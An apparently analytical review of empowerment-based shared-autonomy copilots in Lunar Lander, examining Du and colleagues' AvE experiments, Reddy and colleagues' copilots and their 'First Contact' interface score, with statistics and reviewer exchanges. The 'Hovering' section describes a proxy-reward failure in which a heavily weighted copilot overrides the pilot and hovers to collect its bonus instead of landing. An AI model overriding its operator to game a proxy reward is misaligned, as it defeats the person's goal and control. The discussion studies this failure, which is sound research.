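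The rule compares commands only with one another, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change these decisions. The empowerment bonus changes them because it raises some values more than others. Suppose firing the main engine keeps the lander in the air, where random flights spread out further, and the bonus adds 20 points to each of the three engine-on commands. The best command now has a Q′ of 30, so the cut-off rises to 3 even with α at 0.9. The copilot no longer accepts the pilot's command, which still has a Q′ of 2. A larger empowerment weight can therefore make the copilot override the pilot more often even if the tolerance stays the same.

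The tolerance itself matters a great deal. Reddy and colleagues set it separately for each type of pilot in their main comparison, using values from 0.2 to 0.8. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, later tried eleven values with similar simulated pilots and described the tolerance as a "black-box hyperparameter" that designers have to tune by hand. Du and colleagues mention the tolerance when describing their experiment but do not give its value.

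### What the copilot knows about the goal

The lander copilot has evidence of the pilot's goal in the pilot's recent commands. During training, the reward for a successful landing depends on reaching the flags, so the copilot learns which responses to those commands tend to lead there. On their project page, Du and colleagues describe AvE as helping people although the assistant "has no information about their goal", which is true of the gridworld assistant but not of the lander copilot.

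The reviewer who saw this as a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance also asked Du and colleagues why the reward included landing. Their paper had described such a combination as future work, and the reviewer pointed out that Salge and Polani had already written that empowerment could be combined with explicit task rewards.

In their reply, Du and colleagues accepted the point about implicit inference, but added that the copilot might learn only whatever simpler internal summary of the pilot's intent improves its success. They said the landing reward was necessary because a copilot that pursued only empowerment could fail to help. For future work, they suggested combining their approach with methods that infer goals explicitly. The reviewer considered most of the questions answered.

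The final paper still says that the experiment assists people "without inference", a few sentences before it acknowledges implicit inference. More precisely, the bonus is goal-agnostic, but the copilot as a whole is not. Using the method on a new machine would require a way to tell the copilot, during training, whether each attempt had succeeded. A game does this automatically, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that a person could do it by pressing a button once per attempt.

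### Results with four imperfect pilots

Du and colleagues used the simulated pilots designed by Reddy and colleagues. They first trained a competent pilot that knows where the site is, then used four weaker ones:

- The *Noop* pilot never gives a command.
- The *Sensor* pilot steers towards the site but never uses the main engine.
- The *Noisy* pilot flies like the competent one but gives a wrong command 30 per cent of the time.
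- The *Laggy* pilot also flies like the competent one but repeats its previous command with a probability of 85 per cent at each step.

For each of the four pilots, they trained one copilot with the bonus and one without it, over 500 flights. They then tested every copilot with every pilot. The table shows each pilot's percentage of successful landings with the copilot that suited it best, over 100 flights and averaged across ten random seeds.

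| Pilot | No copilot | Plain copilot | Empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Competent | 58.2 | not reported | not reported |

If each figure comes from 1,000 independent flights, chance alone would typically shift it by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The 1.1-point difference for the Laggy pilot could therefore be due to chance, but the differences for the Noisy and Sensor pilots are far too large to be explained by chance variation between flights. Differences between training runs could add uncertainty, and the results include no measure of that variation.

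The bonus made the greatest difference for the Noisy pilot, probably because this pilot's mistakes are brief. A wrong command usually lasts one or two steps, or a few hundredths of a second, before the pilot gives a sensible one again. A copilot that keeps the lander slow and upright limits the damage from each mistake, so the pilot can continue the landing. The Laggy pilot's commands last almost seven steps on average. It should also benefit from a stable lander, but the plain copilot helped it just as much without the bonus.

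Neither copilot brought these pilots close to the competent pilot's performance. The empowerment copilot closed about 41 per cent of the gap for the Noisy pilot and 55 per cent for the Laggy pilot, but almost nine in ten flights with the other two pilots still failed.

The Noop pilot provides a check on implicit inference because its commands contain no information about where the site is, so the copilot can land between the flags only by luck. The Sensor pilot's commands point towards the site throughout the flight and change direction if the lander passes it, so a copilot that had learned to interpret them should land far more often with this pilot. With the bonus, the copilot landed 10.8 per cent of the time with the Sensor pilot and 9.7 per cent with the Noop pilot, a difference well within chance. Without the bonus, it did worse with the Sensor pilot than with the Noop pilot. In these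 two cases, the copilots seem to have used very little of the information in the Sensor pilot's commands.

Higher landing rates are possible in this game. Reddy and colleagues trained a copilot with the Sensor pilot, and it landed 46 per cent of the time with that pilot and 18 per cent with a silent one. Their main comparison had produced only 6 per cent with the Sensor pilot. They later adjusted the reward to improve performance, which may explain the higher figure.

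A copilot can also help without inferring the pilot's goal from its commands. Reddy and colleagues trained a copilot without a pilot, and it helped the Laggy pilot about as much as one trained with that pilot, with landing rates of 29 and 31 per cent respectively. The control-sharing rule lets reasonable commands through, so the Laggy pilot can steer towards the site while the copilot prevents the worst mistakes. This is close to what a goal-agnostic copilot is supposed to do, although here the behaviour came from the rule and an ordinary task reward.

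### How good the plain copilot was

The result for the Noisy pilot depends partly on a weak baseline. The plain copilot lowered this pilot's success rate from 11.6 to 8.5 per cent. In the original experiments by Reddy and colleagues, which used the same rule and pilots of the same design, a copilot without the bonus raised it:

| Pilot | Alone, Reddy and colleagues | With copilot, Reddy and colleagues | Alone, Du and colleagues | With plain copilot, Du and colleagues |
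|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 11.9% | 38.4% |

If the plain copilot had reached 24 per cent with the Noisy pilot, the bonus would have added about 7 points instead of 22. The studies are not directly comparable, because their pilots came from different training runs and their copilots had different inputs. The baseline also did better with the Laggy pilot than the original had. But its 8.5 per cent with the Noisy pilot is surprisingly low for the best of several copilots. In the cross-tests by Reddy and colleagues, three of four copilots landed between 21 and 23 per cent of the time with that pilot, and the fourth, which had trained without a pilot, landed 4 per cent of the time.

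The tolerance, α, is one possible cause. Reddy and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the Noisy pilot and 0.8 for the Laggy pilot in their main comparison. If Du and colleagues used a single value that suited the Laggy pilot, it may have let through too many of the Noisy pilot's wrong commands. The bonus could then have compensated by lowering the value of destabilizing commands, as in the example above, and a smaller α might have achieved some of the same improvement. Testing both copilots at several tolerances would settle this.

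The length of training could matter as well. Du and colleagues predicted that empowerment would produce a more useful copilot faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested this over 500 flights, which does not show whether a copilot trained without empowerment would catch up with more practice. Tan and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps, or between 1,000 and 4,000 flights. Speed is an advantage for a copilot that has to learn from people, but it matters less if the copilot can practise with a simulated pilot overnight.

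Landing rates also leave out how the other flights ended. With the Laggy pilot, Reddy and colleagues' copilot cut the crash rate from 75 to 19 per cent, a larger change than the rise in successful landings. Just over half of the flights with the copilot ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash. Du and colleagues report only successful landings for their simulated pilots, so readers cannot tell whether the other flights crashed or stayed safely in the air until time ran out. For a drone, avoiding a crash could matter more than raising the landing rate by a few percentage points.

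### Choosing the weight

For the empowerment copilots, Du and colleagues tried values of the weight c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. They published results for this weight only. One reviewer had asked for a more thorough account of how c_emp affects behaviour, since a poor choice could harm the pilot's performance. They replied with a general description of the effect. Du's thesis repeats that description and the same table of landing rates, but adds no results for other weights. The published results therefore do not show how sensitive the benefit is to the choice of weight, such as whether 0.0005 or 0.002 would have worked almost as well.

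Picking the best weight also gives the empowerment copilot an advantage, because the plain copilot has no weight to tune. If the sweep went up in steps of ten, it had seven settings. If all seven were equally good and each measured success rate had a typical error of one point, the best would look about 1.4 points better than it was. This is too little to explain the results for the Noisy or Sensor pilots, but it could account for part of the 3.8 points gained with the Noop pilot. Choosing the weight on separate flights would avoid this bias, but Du and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

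Reporting the best copilot for each pilot affects both columns similarly, so it is less likely to distort the comparison between them. But it makes both copilots look more dependable than they would be with an unfamiliar pilot. In the cross-tests by Reddy and colleagues, the Sensor pilot's success rate ranged from 0 to 46 per cent, depending on which pilot the copilot had trained with. Du and colleagues ran the same kind of test but published only the highest figure for each pilot.

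### Hovering

A higher weight makes the copilot do more to stabilize the lander. Du writes that if the weight is too high, the copilot tends to override the pilot and just hover.

From the air, random commands can scatter the lander in every direction, but close to the ground many of the simulated flights end in nearly the same place because the ground limits where the lander can go. The reviewer who questioned the landing reward noticed this and asked whether the proxy would give the copilot an incentive to prevent landings. Du and colleagues confirmed that it could and included the failure in their video.

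The timing of the rewards makes the problem worse. The copilot receives the landing reward once, when the flight ends, but receives the bonus at every step while the lander stays up. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, the variance while hovering is 200, and future rewards again count for 1 per cent less with each step. A steady bonus of b points per step is then worth about 100b points in total.

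| Weight c_emp | Bonus per step | Value of continuing to hover | Value of landing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 | Land |
| 0.005 | 1 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 100 | Hover |

The penalty for running out of time is little help. When the time limit is ten seconds (500 steps) away, a 100-point penalty counts for less than one point now. By the time the penalty counts for more, the copilot may have too little time left to land.

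Because the proxy does not account for the copilot's overrides, a copilot that hovers and ignores every command still receives the full bonus. Computing the bonus from only the commands the copilot lets through would remove this incentive, but it would not necessarily make the copilot land, since a pilot in full control has more options in the air than on the ground.

### Goals that require giving up options

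Another reviewer asked whether some environments would mislead an assistant based on empowerment. Du and colleagues gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by losing empowerment. On a grid, a person at the closed end of a tunnel one cell wide can reach only three cells within two steps, which gives an empowerment of 1.58 bits, compared with 3.70 bits in the open. An assistant that considered only empowerment would have a reason to keep the person out of the tunnel.

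Landing is a goal of this kind, and the copilot in the experiment handles it because the task reward outweighs the lost bonus. The bonus's weight has to be large enough to stabilize the lander but small enough to let it come down. Such a weight is harder to find when a goal takes away more options or keeps the pilot longer where options are few. It would be harder to find for a drone inspecting the inside of a pipe than for one landing on open ground, because the inspecting drone would lose some of the bonus throughout the task. Du and colleagues do not claim that empowerment alone can solve every assistance task.

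### Pilots who need little help

The most important missing result is the competent pilot's success rate with a copilot. This pilot lands 58.2 per cent of the time alone, so a copilot could correct its remaining mistakes or interfere with its flying. Interference is a realistic possibility because a plain copilot reduced the Noisy pilot's success rate. A copilot that slows every descent could also make a good pilot run out of time on some landings. Reddy and colleagues did not report their competent pilot's success rate with a copilot either, although it landed 72 per cent of the time alone.

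Later work shows that it is easy to include an expert pilot in the tests. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested copilots with expert, laggy and noisy pilots on three teleoperation tasks. Without help, the expert succeeded 99 per cent of the time on two of the tasks and 61 per cent on the third, so on the first two a copilot could lower the success rate far more than it could raise it. The paper reports that its main copilot, which does not use empowerment, performed consistently well with all the pilots.

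The simulated pilots used by Du and colleagues also never change how they fly. One reviewer suggested that a copilot made overly aggressive by too high a weight might alter the behaviour of the person using it. A person might push harder when the lander does not descend, or stop trying to steer. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) studies a related problem, the loss of skill through assistance, using simulated students that learn as they play Lunar Lander. It measures how well they land with and without help. The same test would show whether flying with an empowerment copilot had made a pilot better or worse at flying alone.

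## Lunar lander with human players

Simulated pilots make only the kinds of mistake their designers build in, so Du and colleagues tested whether the empowerment bonus also helps people. They had 20 participants, 11 men and 9 women, play Lunar Lander with two copilots. One copilot's reward included the variance bonus, with the weight of 0.001 that had worked best in the simulations. The other copilot's reward had no bonus.

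The participants were 21 to 49 years old, with an average age of 25. They learned the rules, made 25 practice flights, and then flew 50 times with each copilot. Nobody told them how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 flights with the Laggy pilot, the simulated pilot that tends to repeat its last command, and they kept learning while the participants played.

People improve with practice, so the copilot that came second would have had an advantage. Du and colleagues counterbalanced the order to spread this advantage over both copilots. Counterbalancing doesn't remove effects that occur in only one order. For example, players who started with an erratic copilot might have stayed wary of the next one. A reviewer who saw a copilot take over and crash the lander in the paper's video wondered how such crashes affected the way people played afterwards. Readers can't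 tell from the published results, which don't separate the two orders.

### Landing rates

Participants flew 50 times with each copilot. They landed successfully on 17 per cent of flights with the plain copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot, or about 170 and 330 landings for the whole group. Du gives the same percentages in the thesis.

Du and colleagues compared each person's two success rates using a paired t-test and found a significant difference (p < 0.0001), meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such studies if the two copilots were equally good. The standard deviation between participants was 9 percentage points with the plain copilot and 7 with the empowerment copilot. If each person's two results were unrelated, these figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 21 points for the average gain. The bonus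 made a large difference, but two thirds of flights with the empowerment copilot still failed.

If every participant had a 33 per cent chance of landing on each flight, luck alone would give their success rates over 50 flights a standard deviation of 6.6 points, close to the 7 observed with the empowerment copilot. With a 17 per cent chance, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points, well below the 9 observed with the plain copilot. The participants therefore seem to have differed much more in how well they could use the plain copilot than in how well they could use the empowerment copilot.

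A steadier lander may have allowed weaker players to catch up. The simulations are evidence against another possible explanation, that the empowerment copilot did so much of the flying that the player hardly mattered. With a pilot that never gave a command, even the best empowerment copilot landed only 9.7 per cent of the time, so the participants' commands probably accounted for much of the 33 per cent.

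The copilots used with people had trained with the simulated Laggy pilot, which landed 37 or 38 per cent of the time with the best copilot of either kind. People landed less than half as often as that with the plain copilot, but came within about 4 percentage points of the Laggy pilot's rate with the empowerment copilot. The plain copilot may have learned responses that suited the Laggy pilot's long, repeated commands but worked badly with other pilots' commands. The empowerment bonus rewards the same kind of flying whoever the pilot is, so its benefit may carry over better to new pilots. This comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated figures are for the best of several copilots, and the best one for the Laggy pilot may have trained with a different pilot.

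### A slower, steadier lander

Du and colleagues published pictures of four flights, two of them with the plain copilot. In one of these, the player tries to go right, but the copilot takes over and swings the lander left. In the other, the copilot doesn't slow the lander enough for it to land on its legs, and it crashes. With the empowerment copilot, the lander descends more slowly, and in one flight the copilot steadies it after an approach from an awkward angle. The flights are illustrations, so they don't show how common each behaviour was.

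The participants' comments match the pictures. They generally described the empowerment copilot as steadier, but said it gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. Most could work with this, letting the copilot slow and steady the lander while they steered it to the landing site. They described the plain copilot as inconsistent, saying it did not always steady the lander and sometimes took control and flew away from the site.

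The variance bonus has no term for speed or tilt, so Du and colleagues say the stabilization emerges naturally. They contrast it with hand-designed aids such as *virtual fixtures*, which guide or restrict an operator's movements, and *potential fields*, which treat goals as attracting the machine and obstacles as repelling it.

The bonus may slow the lander down because a slower descent gives the ten randomly simulated flights more time to separate before they reach the ground. The lander's current speed carries all ten in the same direction, so speed by itself does not spread them out. If every random command gives the lander a small independent push, the variance of its position grows roughly with the cube of the time in the air, so doubling the time gives about eight times the variance. This explanation requires simulated flights long enough to reach the ground, and Du and colleagues do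 not say how long theirs were.

A simpler reward, without empowerment, can also produce a steady lander. Reddy and colleagues penalized speed and tilt, and the people who tested their copilot found that it stabilized the lander too aggressively, at the expense of slowing its descent. Du and colleagues did not compare the empowerment bonus with a stronger penalty on speed and tilt. Such a penalty might have raised the landing rate just as much, and would not have needed ten simulated flights at every step.

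The bonus would be more clearly useful on a machine whose designer doesn't know in advance which states are easy to control. "Slow and upright" is an obvious rule for a lander, but the positions that leave an operator the most freedom are harder to describe for a robot arm with seven joints, so a measure that finds them automatically would save more work.

### What the participants reported

After flying with both copilots, participants rated seven statements about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

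| Statement about the copilot | Empowerment | Plain | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It left me enough control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not help enough | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
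| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The last column is necessary because each additional question makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. With seven independent questions and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is 30 per cent. Du and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of questions. After correction, the only significant difference is that participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier.

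Only that one result remains significant under either the Bonferroni correction or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common and more lenient alternative.

The 1.1-point gap in sense of control is the largest in the table, but its p-value implies that people's answers to this question varied about twice as much as their answers about whether the copilot made the task easier. Some participants probably felt much more in control with the empowerment copilot, while others felt no difference or the opposite. If 30 people had given answers with the same average and spread, the difference would have remained significant after the correction. The survey therefore doesn't establish that the empowerment copilot gave people a greater sense of control, or that the two copilots felt alike.

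All seven differences favour the empowerment copilot, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants who had just landed more often may have rated everything about the copilot more highly. Participants still tended to agree that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful controls, with an average rating of 4.5, above the middle of the scale.

Du and colleagues also asked participants which copilot they preferred and which one they had been more successful with, and combined the answers into one score, where 7 means a strong preference for the empowerment copilot. The average was 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2, and the most common answer was 7.

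If 4 means no preference, an average score of 4.9 from 20 participants falls just short of showing a statistically significant preference (p ≈ 0.06). An average this low also means opinion was divided. If eight participants had answered 7, for instance, the other twelve would have averaged 3.5, slightly in favour of the plain copilot.

The answers to the two questions were very closely related. Du and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, of 0.96. For two questions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. People apparently preferred whichever copilot they thought they had succeeded with, so we can't tell from the score whether they would choose a copilot that gave them more control if it landed no more often.

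### More control from fewer commands

Participants had less control over the side thrusters with the empowerment copilot, but they rated their control higher on average. A pilot can have more control over where the lander ends up even with less control over individual commands.

Suppose a pilot is equally likely to want to land on the left or the right. One copilot relays every command unchanged, but the lander falls so fast that it lands on the intended side only 60 per cent of the time. The pilot's choice of side then conveys 0.03 bits of information about where the lander comes down. A second copilot changes a third of the commands to keep the lander level, and it lands on the intended side 90 per cent of the time. The choice now conveys 0.53 bits, even though the pilot's individual commands have less effect.

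Slowing the descent also gives the pilot more time. The pilot can give 150 commands in a three-second descent. If the copilot stretches the descent to six seconds, the pilot can give 300. Even if the copilot changes 100 of them, 200 still take effect.

The variance bonus doesn't guarantee either benefit, because it doesn't depend on whether the copilot obeys the pilot. The pilot's control comes from the sharing rule and the task reward.

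It is also uncertain whether the empowerment copilot overrode more commands, because Du and colleagues do not report how often either copilot changed one. Participants' comments suggest they noticed a loss of thruster control, but on average they agreed less strongly that this copilot overrode *useful* controls. A player may not consider an overridden burst of the left thruster useful if it would have tipped the lander over.

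In another study, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The arm combined the direction the person chose with the robot's own direction, which was straight to the object. When the robot's direction had more weight, people performed better but had less *sense of agency*, the feeling that their own actions were changing things.

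The lander study compared two kinds of assistance rather than two amounts, which may be why its average ratings for control and performance rose together. Collier and colleagues describe a leading theory that the sense of agency weakens when an action's result differs noticeably from what the person expected. The mismatch is obvious when a player steers right and the lander swings left. It is smaller when the copilot only slows the lander as it drifts right, although the copilot has still intervened.

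Collier and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch as the angle between the command a person gives and the command the robot carries out. If someone pushes the joystick forward and the arm moves diagonally forward and right, the angle is 45 degrees. Lunar Lander's six commands have no angles between them, but researchers could count how often the copilot changes the engine setting and how often it changes the steering. These counts would show whether the empowerment copilot took over more of the steering, and whether people whose steering it changed more often felt less in control.

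A survey is also a rough way to measure how much control players feel they have. Psychologists sometimes ask people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, because people tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. Having just won or lost would affect a player's estimates less than their survey answers.

### How much the copilots helped

The paper includes no results for participants flying alone, so readers can compare the two copilots but cannot tell how much either one helped. The plain copilot may have been useless or even harmful, as it was for the simulated Noisy pilot. If it also made people fly worse, some of the 16-point gain from the bonus only offset that harm.

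Unaided success rates from other studies vary too much to provide a reliable baseline for the empowerment study. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), 17 people playing a version with continuous controls landed 1.76 per cent of the time without a copilot, while eight people in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) landed 14 per cent of the time. With a baseline of 14 per cent, the plain copilot would have added about 3 percentage points and the empowerment copilot about 19. With a baseline of 1.76 per cent, the gains would have been about 15 and 31 points. The empowerment copilot probably helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

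In an earlier study by Reddy and colleagues, 12 participants made 20 practice flights, then 30 flights alone and 30 with a copilot, in counterbalanced order. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The copilot flying alone landed less often than the human-copilot teams, but it also crashed less often.

Those participants' success rates aren't a suitable baseline either. Reddy and colleagues found the standard game too hard for people, so they made the lander's legs more resistant to crashing. They also gave the copilot full control whenever the player pressed no key, and added a separate key for deliberately doing nothing. Du and colleagues built on this system but do not say whether they kept these changes.

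The 25 practice flights could have provided a rough baseline if participants made them without a copilot, but Du and colleagues don't report the results. As in the simulations, they also don't report how many failed flights were crashes.

The human study also had no copilot that explicitly infers the pilot's goal, although Reddy and colleagues had already built such copilots for this game. Its result therefore supports adding the empowerment bonus to an ordinary learned copilot, but doesn't show that empowerment works better than goal inference in shared control.

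### How far the result generalizes

The t-test accounts for differences between the 20 participants but not necessarily for differences between copilots. Training the same copilot twice can produce different results, which is why Du and colleagues averaged their simulations over ten random seeds. They do not say whether each participant started with separately trained copilots. If everyone started with copies of the same two copilots, the comparison depends on one training run for each type. The plain copilot could then have been unusually bad, and adding participants would not reveal this.

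The study also tested only one weight for the empowerment bonus, chosen with simulated pilots, and human players might do better with a different one. A lower weight might give them back some control of the side thrusters, while a higher one might help beginners but frustrate experienced players. Testing two or three weights would have shown whether players' sense of control rises with the bonus up to some point and then falls as the copilot starts to hover.

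The participants were mostly young. At least one was 49, so the others must have averaged about 24. Older people may react more slowly and gain more from a slower lander, or they may find it harder to adapt to a copilot that changes their commands. People who depend on an assistive machine every day may value control differently from people playing a game for less than an hour. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot under manual control and under full automation. Automation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

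Lunar Lander suits the empowerment bonus because slowing down makes almost every landing easier. In a task that has a tight deadline or requires a fast manoeuvre, the bonus's steadying effect could lower the success rate.

### Whether the copilots learned from the players

Du and colleagues present the study as a success for real-time training with people, and say the copilot could learn alongside each player because the variance bonus takes little compute. The reviewer who doubted that 50 flights could change a copilot already trained for 500 suggested comparing the copilots before and after they flew with people. The first version of the paper omitted the length of the earlier training. The final version includes the length but not the comparison, and the reviewer wrote that the response had not addressed these concerns.

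The copilot has limited opportunity to learn in 50 flights. In the system built by Reddy and colleagues, the copilot updates its neural network only between flights, because updating at every step can make the game lag. If Du and colleagues kept this arrangement, each copilot had at most 50 rounds of updates with a person.

Participants agreed strongly that the copilots improved, with average ratings of 6.25 for the empowerment copilot and 5.75 for the plain one. But the participants were also getting better at the game, and may have credited the copilot when they landed more often. Adding a third copilot that stopped learning before the participants began would test this. If they reported just as much improvement in that copilot, the ratings would reflect their own progress.

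The main result holds even if the copilots learned nothing from the participants, because people still landed about twice as often with the empowerment copilot as with the plain one. In that case, the empowerment copilot would also be easier to use in practice, since a designer could train it once with a simulated pilot and give it to many people. But there would no longer be evidence that an empowerment copilot can adapt to an individual.

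### No repeat so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the study, either in the same form or with a group of participants flying alone. Du's thesis reports the same experiment, with the same participants and results, and adds no new condition. The 17 and 33 per cent figures therefore come from one group of 20 people.

The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat. Du and colleagues have published their code. Each flight lasts at most 20 seconds, so the original 125 flights take no more than 42 minutes per person. Fifty flights without a copilot would add at most another 17 minutes.

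## Recorded human play and learned interfaces

If influence helps people succeed, as the idea behind empowerment suggests, people operating machines should do better when their commands have more measurable effect on what happens. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) tested this in *First Contact* on recordings from four earlier studies, two of them of Lunar Lander. They then used the same measure to train interfaces that learn to interpret a person's commands.

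The aim was to tune interfaces when nobody knows in advance what each command should do, as with a prosthetic limb controlled by muscle signals. The tuning uses no information about the task, no examples of correct commands and no signal of success, whereas the lander copilots learned from a reward for landing.

### Influence and intuitiveness

Reddy and colleagues score an interface by the mutual information between the person's command and the change that follows it:

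I(xₜ; (sₜ, sₜ₊₁)) = I(sₜ; xₜ) + I(xₜ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

Here xₜ is the command, sₜ is the current state and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. The last term measures influence, which is how much an observer who knows the current state learns about the next one from the command. It resembles one-step effective empowerment because it uses the commands people actually give.

Influence alone doesn't make an interface easy to use. If someone scrambles the letters on a keyboard, each key still types exactly one letter, so a typist has as much influence over the text as before, but most people would type badly on it.

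The term I(sₜ; xₜ) is meant to capture how intuitive the interface is by measuring how well the current state predicts the person's command. This assumes that a confusing interface makes people's commands more random, because they guess under time pressure or try one command after another to see what works. Rewarding predictability alone could also reward an interface that frustrated people so much that they always gave the same command. The term is zero in that case, because it equals H(xₜ) − H(xₜ | sₜ) and both entropies are zero when the command never changes.

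However, something important cancels when the two terms are added:

[H(xₜ) − H(xₜ | sₜ)] + [H(xₜ | sₜ) − H(xₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = H(xₜ) − H(xₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁).

H(xₜ | sₜ), the randomness of the person's commands in a given state, has a minus sign in the first bracket and a plus sign in the second, so it cancels. The total is high when people use a wide range of commands and an observer could work out each command from the change that followed.

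Suppose someone types "asdf" over and over on a keyboard with only those four keys, and the state is the last letter typed. They always press the right key on the normal layout, but the scrambled layout confuses them so much that they press keys at random.

| Layout | Intuitiveness term | Influence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Scrambled | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

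On the normal layout, the last letter completely predicts the next key, so the key adds no information about the next letter. On the scrambled layout, the last letter doesn't help predict the next key, but each key still determines which letter appears. The totals are equal, so the exact score is the same for both keyboards. The score could still favour intuitive interfaces indirectly, for example if confused people often end up in situations where their commands have little effect, but this would need to be tested in experiments.

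Another way to account for intuitiveness is to model what people expect. *LIMIT* (2023) uses mutual information in the opposite direction, to design signals that a machine sends to a person, such as the location of a lost phone. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) points out that this objective does not account for the conventions people expect signals to follow, and adds a term that favours them. A similar term for the keyboard would favour the familiar layout, but the designer would have to know what is familiar, and Reddy and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on such knowledge.

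### Testing the score on recorded play

The recordings contain about 540,000 time steps from five tasks. In one, people typed by looking at one of eight buttons on a screen. In two others, they used their gaze to control a simulated robot arm with seven joints, either to flip a light switch or to reach for a bottle. In the other two, they played Lunar Lander with the arrow keys. One set of Lunar Lander recordings came from the 2018 copilot study and the other from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), in which 12 people played with and without an assistant that accounted for their mistaken expectations of how the lander moves.

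To estimate the score, Reddy and colleagues trained a neural network to tell real command-change pairs from mismatched ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the higher the estimate. They trained each network for only 1,000 steps, because in live use the person would have to wait for training to finish. Such a rough estimate can get the number of bits wrong and still rank interfaces correctly.

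They then compared the score with the reward for the task, such as a bonus for landing between the flags. The score predicted the reward in four of the five tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If the data followed a bell-shaped distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen results would also have the higher reward about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

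The evidence is smaller than the number of time steps suggests, because each data point in these correlations is one person using one interface. The typing task has 36 points and the second lander data set has 24. The correlations can also reflect differences between people. A skilled player may give more consistent commands and earn more reward with any interface, which would produce a correlation even if the score were useless for choosing an interface.

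Averaging over everyone who used each interface removes most of this problem. Each of the five tasks had two interfaces, and in every task the one with the higher average score also had the higher average reward. Guessing would get all five right about 1 time in 32. But for the lander, the result depended on the time horizon used to compute the score.

### The horizon reversal

With a one-step horizon, the score for the 2018 copilot data had a strong negative correlation with reward. Players tended to do worse when an observer could learn more about the lander's next position from their commands.

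Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the way the copilot helped. It prevented crashes, and to do so it had to ignore a large fraction of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next state. But a player who hasn't crashed can still affect where the lander goes, so the copilot increased their influence over later states. They therefore replaced the next state in the formula with the state Δ steps later:

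I(xₜ; (sₜ, sₜ₊Δ)).

The correlation remained negative for short horizons but became positive when the horizon was long enough, including at 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a flight. With a 1,000-step horizon, the score measures how much information a command gives about where the lander ends up.

For example, suppose that every flight starts in the middle of the screen and that the player is equally likely to want to land on the left or the right. They steer towards that side from the first command. Without a copilot, the lander always moves the way the player steers, but it soon goes out of control and comes down on the intended side only 55 per cent of the time. A copilot lets half the commands through and replaces the rest with left or right at random. The lander then moves the way the player steers 75 per cent of the time, but it stays in the air long enough to reach the intended side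 on 80 per cent of flights.

| | First command and next movement | First command and landing side |
|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Copilot | 0.19 bits | 0.28 bits |

Flying without the copilot would score higher than flying with it on a one-step measure, but lower over the whole flight. A designer who relied on the one-step score would have switched off the 2018 copilot, even though Reddy and colleagues had found that it helped every player.

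Reddy and colleagues chose the horizon after seeing the unexpected result. They say so openly, but it weakens the evidence, because a measure with an adjustable setting is more likely to fit some data by chance. They also used the whole-flight horizon for the second lander data set, and the average correlation of 0.43 appears to include both lander results at that setting. Without the lander, the average scores identified the best interface in all three remaining tasks, which guessing between two interfaces would achieve 1 time in 8. A more convincing test would choose the horizon using one group of players and apply it unchanged to another.

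The researchers noticed the negative correlation only because they knew how well each player had done. The score is intended for situations in which nobody has this information, so a designer who chose the wrong horizon would have no such warning. Designers don't need to know where a pilot wants to land, but they do need to know the timescale of the pilot's intended influence, such as whether a command concerns the next moment or the end of the flight. Reddy and colleagues call this requirement the main limit on how generally their method applies.

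Later methods still require this choice. Myers and colleagues criticize earlier assistants, including this one, for modelling empowerment over only one time step. The criticism applies to the original score but not to the version with an adjustable horizon, and their own method has a discount factor that the designer must set. Heitzig and Potham's proposal has two discount factors. One determines how soon a goal must be attainable to count towards a person's power, and the other determines how much the assistant values the person's future power.

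The reversal is only indirectly relevant to AvE, because AvE's variance bonus doesn't depend on whether the copilot follows the pilot's commands. The bonus therefore measures neither the loss of immediate influence that produced the negative correlation nor any gain in the pilot's influence over the landing.

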